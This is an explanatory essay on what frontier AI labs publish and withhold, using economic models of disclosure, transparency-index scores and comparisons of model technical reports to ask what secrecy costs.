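# What frontier AI labs' publication choices reveal about the cost of secrecy

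## What do frontier labs publish, and why might their choices be evidence?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They publish a good deal of research, much of it on safety (making models behave as intended, or measuring and limiting the harm they could do) and interpretability (studying what happens inside a trained model and why it produces its outputs). They publish less about capabilities (making models more able, or cheaper to train and run), and least about how they built their best products.

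People who study the industry disagree about the downsides of this secrecy and who bears them. The labs' publication choices offer some evidence. When a company publishes one result and withholds another, it shows something about what each is worth to it, which economists call a revealed preference, whatever its executives say in public.

### How a lab builds a model

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Those strengths are the model's weights, or parameters. Before training, the lab chooses the network's design, or architecture, which includes its size, its layers and how information moves between them. Most leading models use some version of the transformer, an architecture whose "attention" mechanism lets the model draw more on the parts of its input that matter most.

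*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers prepare data and pretrain a model. They collect raw data, much of it from the internet, then remove duplicates and filter out harmful material. The data mix is their choice of sources and proportions. They then pretrain the model on billions or trillions of examples, using an algorithm that adjusts the weights when the model gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

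The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't ready for customers. Post-training refines it, partly through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. The reward can be based on human judgements or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct. Bengio and colleagues find that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer.

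What a rival could do with a lab's knowledge depends on which part of it leaks.

| Kind of knowledge | What it covers | What a rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | The design of the network | Build the same design without paying for the ones that failed |
| Data mix | Sources, proportions and filtering | Assemble a similar training set, given access to the same sources |
| Training recipe | The full procedure: optimiser settings, stages, reinforcement learning | Skip much of the trial and error that precedes a large training run |
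| Scaling study | How performance changes with model size, data or computing power | Estimate what a bigger model will gain before paying for it |
| Efficiency technique | A way to reach the same performance with less computing power or memory | Train or run an equal model for less money |
| Weights | The trained parameters themselves | Run and adapt the model at once, without learning how to make its successor |

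A rival can also learn from a product without reading anything about it. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues point out that this spreads abilities even from closed models, though it cannot directly advance the frontier because it needs an existing teacher.

### The forms disclosure takes

Outside researchers review a conference paper, which normally describes its method in enough detail for others to check. A preprint is the same sort of document, posted without waiting for review. Blog posts have no fixed standard. A technical report accompanies a model and looks like a scientific paper, but the lab alone decides how much of the method to include. A system card, also issued with a model, mostly covers tests of the model's abilities and risks. Labs sometimes also release code, which may be the program that trained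 the model or only a tool for running it. When a lab releases open weights, anyone can download the model's trained parameters, but the lab may or may not release the training data and recipe.

Developers can release each of these parts separately. Commercial developers seldom release them all, because they want to keep a competitive edge, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Even labs with "open source" models typically release the weights but not the training code or a clear description of the training data (Björkegren, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, 2026). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored developers out of 100 on what they disclose. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential developers of open-weight models, averaged 30, well below the overall mean of just under 41.

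### From open papers to closed reports

In 2017, Google researchers described the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*. Anyone could use the design, and OpenAI used it for its GPT models. Publishing such work was normal at the time. Technology companies had been recruiting academics by offering them bigger salaries and promising that they could keep publishing (Albergotti, 2024, *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That's a problem for innovation*). When OpenAI was founded in 2015, it said it would encourage its researchers to publish code, and it released the first GPT with code and weights.

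By 2020 the practice was mixed. OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-3 and sold access to the model online, but it also published a long paper that included the training settings. EleutherAI, an independent research collective, used those settings for its own model.

Frontier labs became more secretive in 2023. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 left out the architecture and the computing power used in training, and *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) describes how documentation of the later models became scattered across system cards, launch posts and product pages. Google shared little about how its Gemini models work. When Albergotti asked the head of a major AI company in early 2024 whether it would publish its discoveries, the CEO "looked at me like I was crazy". Anthropic told him it was committed to publishing all its safety research but held back capabilities findings for competitive reasons.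 Google DeepMind later imposed a six-month embargo on some papers, according to press reports collected in a 2025 forum post, *On closed door AI safety research*.

### What Ben Cottier expected in 2022

Just before the field became secretive, Ben Cottier traced how GPT-3 and eight similar models were developed and how knowledge passed between their developers, in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 within seven months of the GPT-3 paper. The first successful attempt to replicate GPT-3, by Meta, took 23 months.

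Cottier attributed the delay mainly to the cost of computing power, and then to a shortage of people with the right engineering experience. Algorithmic ideas were not much of an obstacle because most of them were public, so his finding is a poor guide to how long imitators need when labs stop publishing. Google and DeepMind already had the chips and the staff, but they lacked the insight that models like GPT-3 were so useful and improved so predictably with size. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had not published its papers, it would have taken about six months for anyone else to discover this, with a 90 per cent interval of one to eighteen months.

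Cottier also asked why companies published so much. Labs in his sample almost always published architectures and training settings, but they released no training code for five of the nine models and the full dataset for only one. His best explanation was recruitment, together with the norms of science. Strong researchers want their work to be credible and checkable, so they prefer employers who let them show how they did it. Publishing the settings also saved imitators relatively little. Cottier estimated the saving at around 8 per cent of the computing cost of replicating GPT-3, or some $440,000, when OpenAI had spent perhaps $49 million on computing for the original.

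Cottier nonetheless gave 70 per cent odds that the three leading developers, then Google, DeepMind and OpenAI, would become more closed on average, because he expected the value of a lead and of commercial secrets to outweigh the reasons to publish. He was right about the direction, and within months GPT-4's report omitted even the model's architecture, which he had found labs still had a strong incentive to publish. Either recruitment was a weaker reason to publish than he thought or the secrets had become much more valuable, and the change of policy alone doesn't show which.

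Later evidence suggests the same thing, though it is noisy. The average score in the transparency index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues had rewritten the indicators and added new companies before the 2025 scoring, which may explain part of the drop. But they also found that some companies had stopped disclosing information they used to share. Among the six companies scored in all three years, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-last.

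Cottier also forecast that, for at least five years, some developer able to keep up with the closed labs would react to them by releasing its models on purpose. This has held so far. Meta released its first Llama models in 2023, and Mistral in France and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China later released theirs. Björkegren reports that the number of open-weight models has since grown faster than the number of closed ones, and that the performance gap has shrunk.

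### The dispute over who pays for secrecy

Some people argue that secrecy mainly harms safety. Daniel Kokotajlo made this case in 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expects the first AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task to stay secret for months, with only a few dozen people responsible for working out whether it can be trusted. He estimates that opening the process to outside scientists would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. He used to think openness was harmful because it would start a race, but changed his mind when he concluded that the race was happening anyway.

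Outside evaluators already face a milder form of the problem. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, questioned four companies for a report on the danger of losing control of their models. A METR researcher explains in Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* that every question needed an obvious link to that danger, which ruled out asking a company to "describe your training process in detail". The evaluators could therefore investigate concerns they already had, but had little chance of discovering new ones.

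*On closed door AI safety research* adds that when labs hide their findings, their teams repeat one another's work. That waste might be welcome in capabilities research because it slows progress, but it has no such benefit in safety research.

The other camp replies that capability research needs open science just as much. François Chollet, who created the ARC test of machine reasoning, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that OpenAI had set back progress towards human-level AI by "probably like 5-10 years". Mike Knoop, with whom Chollet had just launched a prize for solving ARC, said that open sharing had produced the transformer in the first place, and that closed labs were betting that their own staff could out-invent everyone else. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) makes the broader claim that every architectural breakthrough up to the transformer relied on openly available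 earlier work.

The history is sound, but Chollet's estimate is weakly supported. It combines the effects of two causes, the end of publishing and the hype that drew researchers into language models, and he gave no calculation for either. Capabilities also kept improving after the labs stopped publishing. In July 2025, two years into the closed period, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Models might have reached those scores sooner if the labs had kept publishing. Nobody has observed that alternative, but a delay of five years or more seems hard to reconcile with such fast progress.

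It is easier to defend the smaller claim that secrecy slows the followers. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), which models how developers with smaller budgets catch up with the leaders, assumes that everyone shares in improvements to algorithms and data. If frontier companies keep those improvements to themselves, followers could catch up much more slowly. That would hurt the field, but it is the reason a lab keeps its improvements secret.

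Openness might also slow capabilities progress. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) presents an economic model of a race among N labs. If they all publish every capability finding immediately, each has a 1/N chance of winning however much it contributes, so no lab has a private reason to hurry. The AI Futures Project reasons similarly in its *AI 2040 transparency plan*, which describes algorithmic advantages as the companies' main protection against competitors. This slowdown requires every lab to publish all its findings immediately, which no lab does.

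Both camps can be right that secrecy does harm while disagreeing about how much. The harm depends largely on whether a lab can replace what it no longer gets from outside. In capabilities research, a lab has the money and a strong commercial incentive to try. In safety research, much of the benefit goes to people outside the lab, which weakens that incentive, and many of the people who would do the work have no access to the newest models.

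### Why the labs' choices count

Outsiders are badly placed to assess the cost of secrecy because they rarely know how companies develop the most advanced models. The labs have seen the unpublished results, including the failures, and can judge better than anyone how many months a competitor would save by learning a given secret. They also have far more to lose than outside commentators if they get this wrong. Publishing too much gives away a lab's lead, while publishing too little may drive away researchers who want their names on papers.

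A lab's publication choices are evidence about the cost of secrecy to that lab. The cost to all labs and researchers together may be far larger, and no single company has to weigh it. Anthropic's stated policy is to publish safety research and withhold capabilities research, a split that a general preference for secrecy would not produce. But such a choice shows only which option a lab prefers, not how strongly.

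## What can a decision to publish or withhold show about a lab's beliefs?

Outsiders can't work out why OpenAI withheld GPT-4's architecture, or why any lab withholds a result, without a more exact account of what labs consider when deciding whether to publish.

### The choice as an inequality

Suppose a lab must decide whether to publish a finished result. Publishing may bring several benefits. It may help the lab hire and keep researchers (R) and improve its reputation with customers, investors and regulators (P, for prestige). If other developers adopt the result, their models may become safer (S), though this counts only as far as the lab cares about it. Outsiders may find mistakes or build on the work in ways the lab can use (F, for feedback).

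On the other side is G, the amount by which publishing leaves rivals better off than if the lab had kept quiet. G is small if they would have found the same thing within weeks. The lab's resulting loss is λG. A rival that uses the result to take the lab's customers harms the lab, but a rival that uses it in a market where the lab sells nothing does not, so λ is usually between 0 and 1. It could exceed 1 in a price war, where the lab may lose more than its rivals gain. Writing up the work also costs W.

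The lab publishes when:

R + P + S + F > λG + W

Every term is the lab's own estimate at the time, so a decision is evidence of what the lab believed, and the lab may have been wrong. Harm to other labs or to the public is included only if the lab cares about it.

Here is an example with two items, a trick that makes training cheaper and an interpretability result. The numbers are invented, and amounts are in millions of dollars.

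| | Training trick | Interpretability result |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting (R) | 12 | 3 |
| Reputation (P) | 4 | 2 |
| Safety (S) | 0 | 4 |
| Feedback (F) | 4 | 1 |
| **Total benefit** | **20** | **10** |
| Rivals' gain (G) | 200 | 10 |
| Share at the lab's expense (λ) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Harm from rivals' gain (λG) | 80 | 2 |
| Writing up (W) | 1 | 1 |
| **Total cost** | **81** | **3** |
| Decision | Withhold | Publish |

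Publishing the trick would be worth $20 million to this lab, twice as much as publishing the interpretability result, yet the lab withholds the trick. An outsider would be wrong to conclude from this that the lab sees no value in open capabilities research.

An outsider can conclude only that the benefits of publishing the trick came to no more than $81 million. The lab would have withheld it whether those benefits were worth nothing or $80 million. The benefits of publishing the interpretability result must have exceeded $3 million, but they could have been $4 million or $400 million. Even these limits assume that the outsider can estimate the costs, and G and λ are hard to estimate without knowing what the trick does.

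An unexpected decision, such as publishing an efficiency technique or withholding a safety finding, can reveal more than a long run of predictable ones. If the lab had published the trick, it must have valued the benefits at more than $81 million, which would be strong evidence that it prized openness. If it had withheld the interpretability result, either it valued the benefits at less than $3 million or the list of costs was missing something.

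A lab's response when one factor changes can also show what it believes. Suppose a competitor independently publishes a training trick that the lab has withheld. Rivals would now gain almost nothing from the lab's version, so if the lab still doesn't publish, it must expect too little benefit to justify the effort of writing it up. This test is imperfect because the competitor has also taken most of the credit, which reduces the benefit of publishing.

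### Evidence from other industries

Nobody has measured all these terms for an AI lab, but economists have checked whether ordinary companies behave as the inequality predicts. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) is the largest such study. The figures below come from the 2020 manuscript of the same title.

A study of 3,807 American manufacturing companies from 1980 to 2015 used about 800,000 scientific papers and 1.3 million patents. It treated citations of a company's papers in its own patents as evidence that the company was using its science, and citations in other companies' patents as evidence that the science had leaked. It gave more weight to citations by companies whose product markets overlapped more closely with those of the company that published the paper.

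Companies published more when their own inventions used their research and less when rivals' inventions did. In a simple comparison, a 10 per cent rise in citations from a company's own patents went with about 0.7 per cent more papers, and the same rise in citations from rivals' patents went with about 0.7 per cent fewer. But a promising field attracts a company and its rivals at the same time, so this comparison could understate how much rivals' use discourages publication. A second estimate used differences in state tax credits, which change how much rivals invent without changing how promising the science is. The effect of rivals' use doubled to about 1.4 per cent fewer papers, while the effect of own use was 0.9 per cent more. Roughly 0.6 of an extra citation from a company's own patents was enough to offset one from a rival's.

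The stock market showed the same pattern. Investors valued a company's research more when the company used it and less when rivals did. This suggests that the harm from leakage outweighed any prestige from being cited by a rival. If companies published mainly to impress people, a rival's citation should have raised their value.

The data also give a rough idea of λ. Companies with cited papers averaged 8.6 citations a year from other companies' patents, but only 3.1 after weighting for how directly the companies competed. Much of what leaked therefore went to companies that posed little threat. Frontier labs sell similar products to the same customers, so their λ is probably higher.

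More corporate science also leaked to rivals. In 1990, a company's patents were as likely to cite its own science as a rival's, but by 2015 they were twice as likely to cite a rival's, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research* (2021). Arora and colleagues calculate that the overall change in who used corporate science could explain up to 40 per cent of the fall in corporate publications over the period.

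The researchers don't claim to have proved cause and effect. Their results are also hard to apply to AI because they counted papers, and a company can produce fewer papers either by withholding more of its research or by doing less of it. They think companies mostly do less, but frontier labs have clearly not cut back on research. The study therefore supports the idea that companies respond to what rivals gain, but it can't show how often they respond by withholding finished research.

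Habibi (2025), in *Open Sourcing GPTs*, studies which developers release their language models openly. A model that scored 10 points higher (out of 100) than the best existing open model was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to be open. That fits the inequality, because rivals have more to gain from a model with a bigger lead. Big technology companies were also more likely than other for-profit developers to release a model of the same quality. Habibi attributes this to their ability to build an improved model into many of their own products, whereas a small company needs to sell access to the model straight away. Big companies therefore get more out of feedback, in the inequality's terms. They may also receive a lot of feedback, since research activity among language-model researchers rose after Meta released LLaMA. But this evidence only covers the release of models, and a company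 can release a model while hiding how it made it.

### What silence costs

A lab's reputation also depends on what people assume when it says nothing. The accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia modelled this problem in 1983, and *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) explains his model step by step. A manager has private information about an asset's value and wants the highest possible market price. Disclosing the information reduces the asset's value by a fixed amount, c, because competitors can use it. Traders know that the manager has the information, and if the manager stays silent, they adjust the price to reflect what they infer from the silence.

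In a simplified version with invented numbers, the asset is equally likely to be worth any amount from 0 to 100, and disclosure costs 10. The manager discloses any value above a threshold, which in this case is 20. Traders who hear nothing assume the asset is worth between 0 and 20 and pay the average, 10. A manager whose asset is worth exactly 20 would also end up with 10 after paying the disclosure cost, so disclosing and staying quiet give the same result. If the asset is worth more than 20, the manager does better by disclosing it than by staying quiet, and the reverse is true below 20. If the disclosure cost rises to 20, the threshold rises to 40.

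If disclosure costs nothing, the threshold disappears and the manager discloses everything. Traders would assume the worst about any withheld news, so a manager with slightly better news would disclose it to avoid being grouped with the rest. Once disclosure has a cost, traders can't tell whether a silent manager has bad news or news that just isn't good enough to justify the cost. AI labs benefit from the same ambiguity. When everyone knows that a lab has commercial secrets to protect, people are less likely to read a gap in its report as a sign of embarrassing results.

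As Richarson (2001) explains in *Discretionary Disclosure*, Verrecchia showed in 1990 that more precise information lowers the threshold for disclosure, because withholding it does a company more damage. By the same logic, a lab should find it harder to keep quiet about a standard test that everyone knows it ran than about a vague worry. The 1983 model assumes that disclosure costs the same whatever the news, which is a poor fit for a training trick, since rivals gain more from a trick that works better. In *Voluntary Disclosure when Private Information and Proprietary Costs are Jointly Determined*, Verrecchia, Kim and Taylor (2020) instead let the cost of disclosure grow with the manager's information advantage. If a lab's costs grow in this way, it may stay silent because its result is so good.

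### The bargain inside the lab

This section has so far treated the lab as a single decision-maker, but its researchers often want to publish their work more than it does. In *Contracting over the disclosure of scientific knowledge*, Gans, Murray and Stern (2017) model the two sides as bargaining over whether and how to disclose. Scientists value publishing as part of what economists call a "taste for science", while disclosure can weaken the firm's competitive position.

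Suppose a researcher would accept $100,000 less in pay for the freedom to publish a paper. If publishing it would cost the company $60,000, both can gain by agreeing to publication and a pay cut between those two amounts. If it would cost $150,000, the company does better to pay the full salary and keep the secret. The saving on pay is part of R, so a paper that seems to be published for the public's benefit may be part of a researcher's compensation. A secretive lab may know how much its staff value openness and be paying them to do without it.

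### Other explanations for the same choice

The inequality depends on the lab being free to choose, but the law requires some disclosures. The EU's AI Act requires developers who put general-purpose models on the European market to publish a summary of their training content. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Publishing these documents shows only that a lab would rather comply than face penalties or leave the market.

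Comparing what a lab published before and after the law took effect, and checking how far it goes beyond the minimum, helps show which disclosures are voluntary. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all issued safety frameworks in 2023 or 2024, so SB 53 can't explain why they first did so, although it may explain why they continue. The EU's template asks for the main sources of data but not the exact mix, so a lab that gives the mix has chosen to. What a lab leaves out can be informative too, because redactions are choices even in a compulsory document. SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets from what they publish, but they have to describe the kind of information they removed and justify removing it.

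A lab may also withhold something because nobody had time to write it up. This is most plausible for training code, which may need months of tidying before outsiders could run it, and it may partly explain why the developers in Ben Cottier's sample so often kept theirs back. It is a poor explanation for a missing number, since OpenAI could have given GPT-4's parameter count in one line of a report it was already writing. Redactions are even better evidence of a deliberate choice, because somebody had already written the text and then did extra work to remove it. If a court case or leak reveals a finished paper that was never published, lack of time to write it is also ruled out.

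Counting a lab's papers too soon can make delay look like secrecy. Under a six-month embargo like the one reported at Google DeepMind, a paper finished in March won't appear until September, so someone counting in June would record it as withheld. Researchers can avoid this mistake by finding out when the work was done, for instance from the model version it used, and then following work of the same age for a year or two.

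A deliberate delay is more informative than permanent silence because it gives both a lower and an upper bound on the cost of publishing. In March the cost was greater than the benefits, and by September it was smaller. Zhu points out that Verrecchia's model predicts this if a secret loses its value over time. But managers may also delay bad news in the hope that good news will offset it. If labs delay because of competition, they should hold back commercially useful techniques for longer than useless ones, whether or not the results are flattering. If they delay to avoid embarrassment, they should publish the unflattering results last.

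Some withheld work is invisible to outsiders, so a lab that publishes 50 safety papers and suppresses five looks the same to them as one that publishes 50 and suppresses 500. Verrecchia's traders know that the manager has information, but outsiders often don't know whether a lab ran an experiment, so silence does the lab less damage. The safest conclusions are therefore about things that must exist, such as a model's architecture and data mix, because anyone can see when a report omits them. For failed experiments and abandoned papers, the evidence has to come from people with inside knowledge, such as former employees or evaluators with access to internal records. Their accounts are biased toward scandals, which people are more likely to leak than dull results that nobody bothered to submit.

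The last difficulty is that a lab's decision may not reflect a single view of what openness is worth. Researchers may want a paper for their careers, while executives may worry about competitors and lawyers about lawsuits. For example, a lab might hide the sources in its data mix even if no rival could use the information, because authors and publishers have sued several developers for training on their work. The inequality leaves out legal risk, and anyone who overlooks that risk will overestimate how much the lab fears its competitors.

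Comparing the kinds of information a lab withholds can help show its reasons. Copyright claims give a lab a reason to hide where its text came from, but not how many layers its network has. If the lab is equally secretive about both, lawsuits can't be the whole explanation. It would also help to know who must approve a paper, who can block it, and whether decisions changed when those people were replaced. The most direct evidence is an internal email in which someone explains why the lab is withholding a result, particularly if they wrote it before anyone outside the lab had asked.

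## Which kinds of work appear, and which details are missing?

Most private AI companies publish hardly any research. John Ioannidis, who studies scientific practice at Stanford, and his colleagues searched for papers from all 317 private AI companies valued above $1 billion that existed between 1998 and 2025. They posted the results as a preprint in July 2026. *More Than Half of AI Start-ups Have Never Published a Research Paper* (Xu, 2026) summarises them for a Chinese science newspaper.

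The team counted a paper only if its first or corresponding author worked at the company, which it took as a sign that the company had contributed substantially to the research. More than half of the companies had no such paper. The others had 1,389 peer-reviewed papers and 688 preprints, or 2,077 in total. In 2025 the companies together produced about one in every thousand AI papers.

The top 5 per cent of companies, about 16 in all, received more than 90 per cent of the citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40 per cent. Yet only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had five or more qualifying papers.

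The count of eight makes OpenAI look more closed than it is. A large lab's paper can have dozens of authors but only one first author, so the count excludes most of the people who did the work. Many employees work in sales or product engineering, or joined too recently to have led five papers.

The study also has larger gaps. It leaves out Google and Meta because their shares trade publicly, and it leaves out blog posts and technical reports, where start-ups announce much of their work. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, told reporters that start-ups move too fast for peer review, which can take months or years. He thinks the choice between a journal and a blog matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check its results and build on them.

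A company that publishes no papers may be keeping its discoveries secret, or it may not have made any. Ioannidis is alert to the second possibility because in 2015 he was the first to publicly question why Theranos, a blood-testing company later exposed as fraudulent, had so little peer-reviewed research. But AI companies also have an ordinary commercial reason not to publish. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas points out that a drug company can publish a finding and still protect it with a patent, whereas AI companies often gain little from disclosure. Google patented parts of the transformer, but according to Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta, nobody pays Google to use it.

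### What the papers are about

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) cover the big technology companies that Ioannidis's team left out. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They included research posts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's websites but excluded system cards. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, they credited OpenAI with half a paper.

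| Institution | Papers, adjusted for authorship | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 72 |
| Microsoft | 369 | 32 |
| Meta | 64 | 196 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 131 |
| Six universities together | 3,578 | 22 |

OpenAI and Anthropic together published about an eighth as much as Google DeepMind, but their papers received far more citations on average. This is consistent with the two companies publishing only their most important work, although papers connected to famous products may attract citations regardless of their importance.

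The citation totals are rough. Meta's is probably too low because the researchers didn't collect papers from its website. They also lacked a full record of OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three-quarters.

About 16 per cent of the companies' papers concerned safety and reliability, compared with 12 per cent of the universities'. Google DeepMind and Microsoft wrote nearly nine-tenths of the corporate papers, so the companies' figure mostly reflects their work. The definition of safety is also broad, and includes privacy, bias and any work that makes models more reliable.

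In their safety research, the companies concentrated on alignment (getting a model to behave as people intend) and on testing models, mostly before release. Universities did much more of the influential work on ethics and bias. Neither group wrote much about what happens once the public is using a model. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, and found them in only 4 per cent of corporate papers and 6 per cent of academic ones.

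They argue that companies have economic and reputational reasons to avoid studying harm from their own products. Their figures support this only for some subjects. Relative to their total output, the companies wrote about a third as much as the universities on misinformation and two-fifths as much on medicine. But they wrote about the same amount on flattery, persuasion and similar behaviour, and twice as much on hallucinations and other factual errors. Neither group wrote much about copyright. The companies published only two papers on it, although developers faced nearly 30 lawsuits, and the universities published only three, from more than twice as many papers overall.

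Google DeepMind's output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Strauss and colleagues suggest that it may have been withholding papers for competitive reasons, and that it was also changing from a pure research lab into one that develops a product, Gemini. But Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published noticeably less, and they had no such product to protect, so part of the fall may come from how the database collects papers.

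### Why a lab's safety share can mislead

Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) compares labs by the proportion of their publications that concern safety. It covers 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. Finke had a language model classify each title, then estimated how each lab's safety share had changed over time. OpenAI's share was rising, Google DeepMind's was rising slightly, and Anthropic's was clearly falling.

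Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company came mostly from its output around 2023. His evidence is weak. The 90 per cent confidence intervals for the three labs overlapped or nearly did, and a reader of the forum version pointed out that he had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog. The reader listed 15 posts that appeared only there, compared with 86 Anthropic posts in Finke's whole sample. Finke himself noted that Anthropic's product teams might have started to post more.

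Even in a complete list of a lab's publications, a rising share of safety papers can be a sign of growing secrecy. Suppose a lab finishes 90 capabilities papers and 10 safety papers in a year. If it publishes everything, safety makes up 10 per cent of its published papers. If it withholds 80 of the capabilities papers, safety makes up 50 per cent, although the lab has done no more safety research.

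Another commenter on Finke's post made much the same objection. The commenter cared about how much of the work on frontier language models concerns safety, and the labs publish too little of that work for outsiders to tell. Google DeepMind also does a lot of scientific research unrelated to Gemini, which it can publish freely. This makes its safety share look smaller, regardless of what it does about Gemini's safety.

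Counting safety papers avoids the problem of the missing capabilities papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 analysis, used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences since 2019. Safety papers rose from 0.3 per cent of the total in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. Google DeepMind researchers contributed to 107 of them, OpenAI researchers to 74 and Anthropic researchers to 51. Even if no paper involved more than one of these labs, that is only about a tenth of the 2,328 safety papers, though the method probably missed some affiliations.

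Interpretability was the largest subject, with 657 papers, followed by alignment training with 457. Only nine papers covered control, which means keeping a system safe even if the model inside it is trying to misbehave, and only five covered model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study them. Labs often publish such work on their own websites, so the conference record is a better guide to what academic reviewers accept than to everything the labs have released.

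### Papers that appear are usually complete

When companies do publish at conferences, they tend to explain what they did. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) checked 56,800 papers from five conferences between 2014 and 2024 for seven things another team would need to repeat the work, including the code, data, hardware and experimental settings.

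The share of papers with at least one author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and then fell. Documentation in industry papers improved over the same years. Academic papers were better documented until 2017, but from 2018 industry papers were ahead in most comparisons. Across the whole period, industry led in 200 of 378 comparisons and academia in 177, a difference that could be due to chance.

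Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now publish mainly work whose code and data no longer give them an advantage. The pattern is consistent with that explanation, but the study counts a paper as industry work if even one author worked at a company of any kind. The fall in industry's share also doesn't prove that companies withheld more, because the total number of papers grew tenfold over the decade.

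If the suggestion is right, a company decides most of what to keep secret before it submits anything. It publishes only the results it is willing to describe properly, so a reader of the finished papers sees few obvious gaps. Reports that accompany a new model can have more obvious gaps, because the lab wants to announce the model whether or not it is willing to explain it.

### What model reports leave out

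The turning point was OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* in March 2023. It gave GPT-4's scores on professional exams and many other tests, but described the model only as a transformer that OpenAI trained on public and licensed data and then refined with human feedback. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, computing power, dataset construction and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

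OpenAI also said it planned to give more details to outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh its concerns about competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. That comparison is close to the inequality in the previous section. But OpenAI gave the two concerns together, so the statement doesn't show whether either alone would have been enough.

Later documents from other labs had similar gaps. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 ran to more than 100 pages but left out the models' size and design. It listed the kinds of data Anthropic had used, such as public web pages, licensed material and synthetic data, but not their proportions. Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 was a little more open, disclosing the general type of architecture and the chips Google had used, but not the number of parameters.

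*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) is a full report on an open-weight model that the American start-up Arcee AI built with two other companies, Prime Intellect and DatologyAI. The best-known open account of reinforcement learning is *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which explains how DeepSeek trained a model to reason.

| Item | GPT-4 report, 2023 | Claude 4 system card, 2025 | OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b card, 2025 | Sirovatka and colleagues on Trinity Large, 2026, with DeepSeek-R1 for reinforcement learning |
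|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Withheld | Withheld | 116.8 billion, 5.1 billion active at a time | 400 billion, 13 billion active at a time |
| Architecture | Transformer, no details | Withheld | Detailed | Detailed |
| Data sources and proportions | Public and licensed data, no proportions | Kinds of source, no proportions | Main subjects only; "trillions of tokens" | 17 trillion tokens in three phases, with amounts of synthetic data but no share for each source |
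| Computing power | Withheld | Withheld | 2.1 million hours on H100 chips | 2,048 B300 chips |
| Optimiser | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld | Named, with learning rates and batch sizes |
| Reinforcement learning | Human feedback, few details | General methods only | Similar to the method for o3 | Algorithm, reward rules and training stages |
| Evaluations | Extensive | Extensive | Extensive | Standard benchmarks |

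In Trinity Large and gpt-oss, each layer contains many small networks called experts, and the model uses only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token. The optimiser is the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training, and its learning rate controls how large each adjustment is.

Outsiders can use some disclosed details to calculate undisclosed ones. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per active parameter per token. For Trinity Large, that means 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion, or about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Reversing the calculation for gpt-oss-120b gives only a loose upper limit on the number of training tokens, because OpenAI didn't disclose how efficiently its chips ran.

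Sirovatka and colleagues also describe what went wrong. Their early runs for Trinity Large were unstable because of the way the model assigned tokens to experts, so they switched to a new load-balancing method and give its formula and settings. They also tried another way of splitting text into tokens, which needed about 29 per cent fewer tokens for English, but dropped it when it didn't give them a better model. A rival who reads this can avoid repeating the experiments, but the closed labs' model documents contain almost no such detail, so a rival has to spend money making the same mistakes.

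Arcee has good reasons to be so open. It sells to organisations that want to run and adapt models themselves, and Sirovatka and colleagues write that such customers often need to know where the training data came from. Yet even Sirovatka and colleagues don't reveal how much of the data came from each source. DatologyAI, which prepared all of it, specialises in data curation, so the exact mix is close to being its product.

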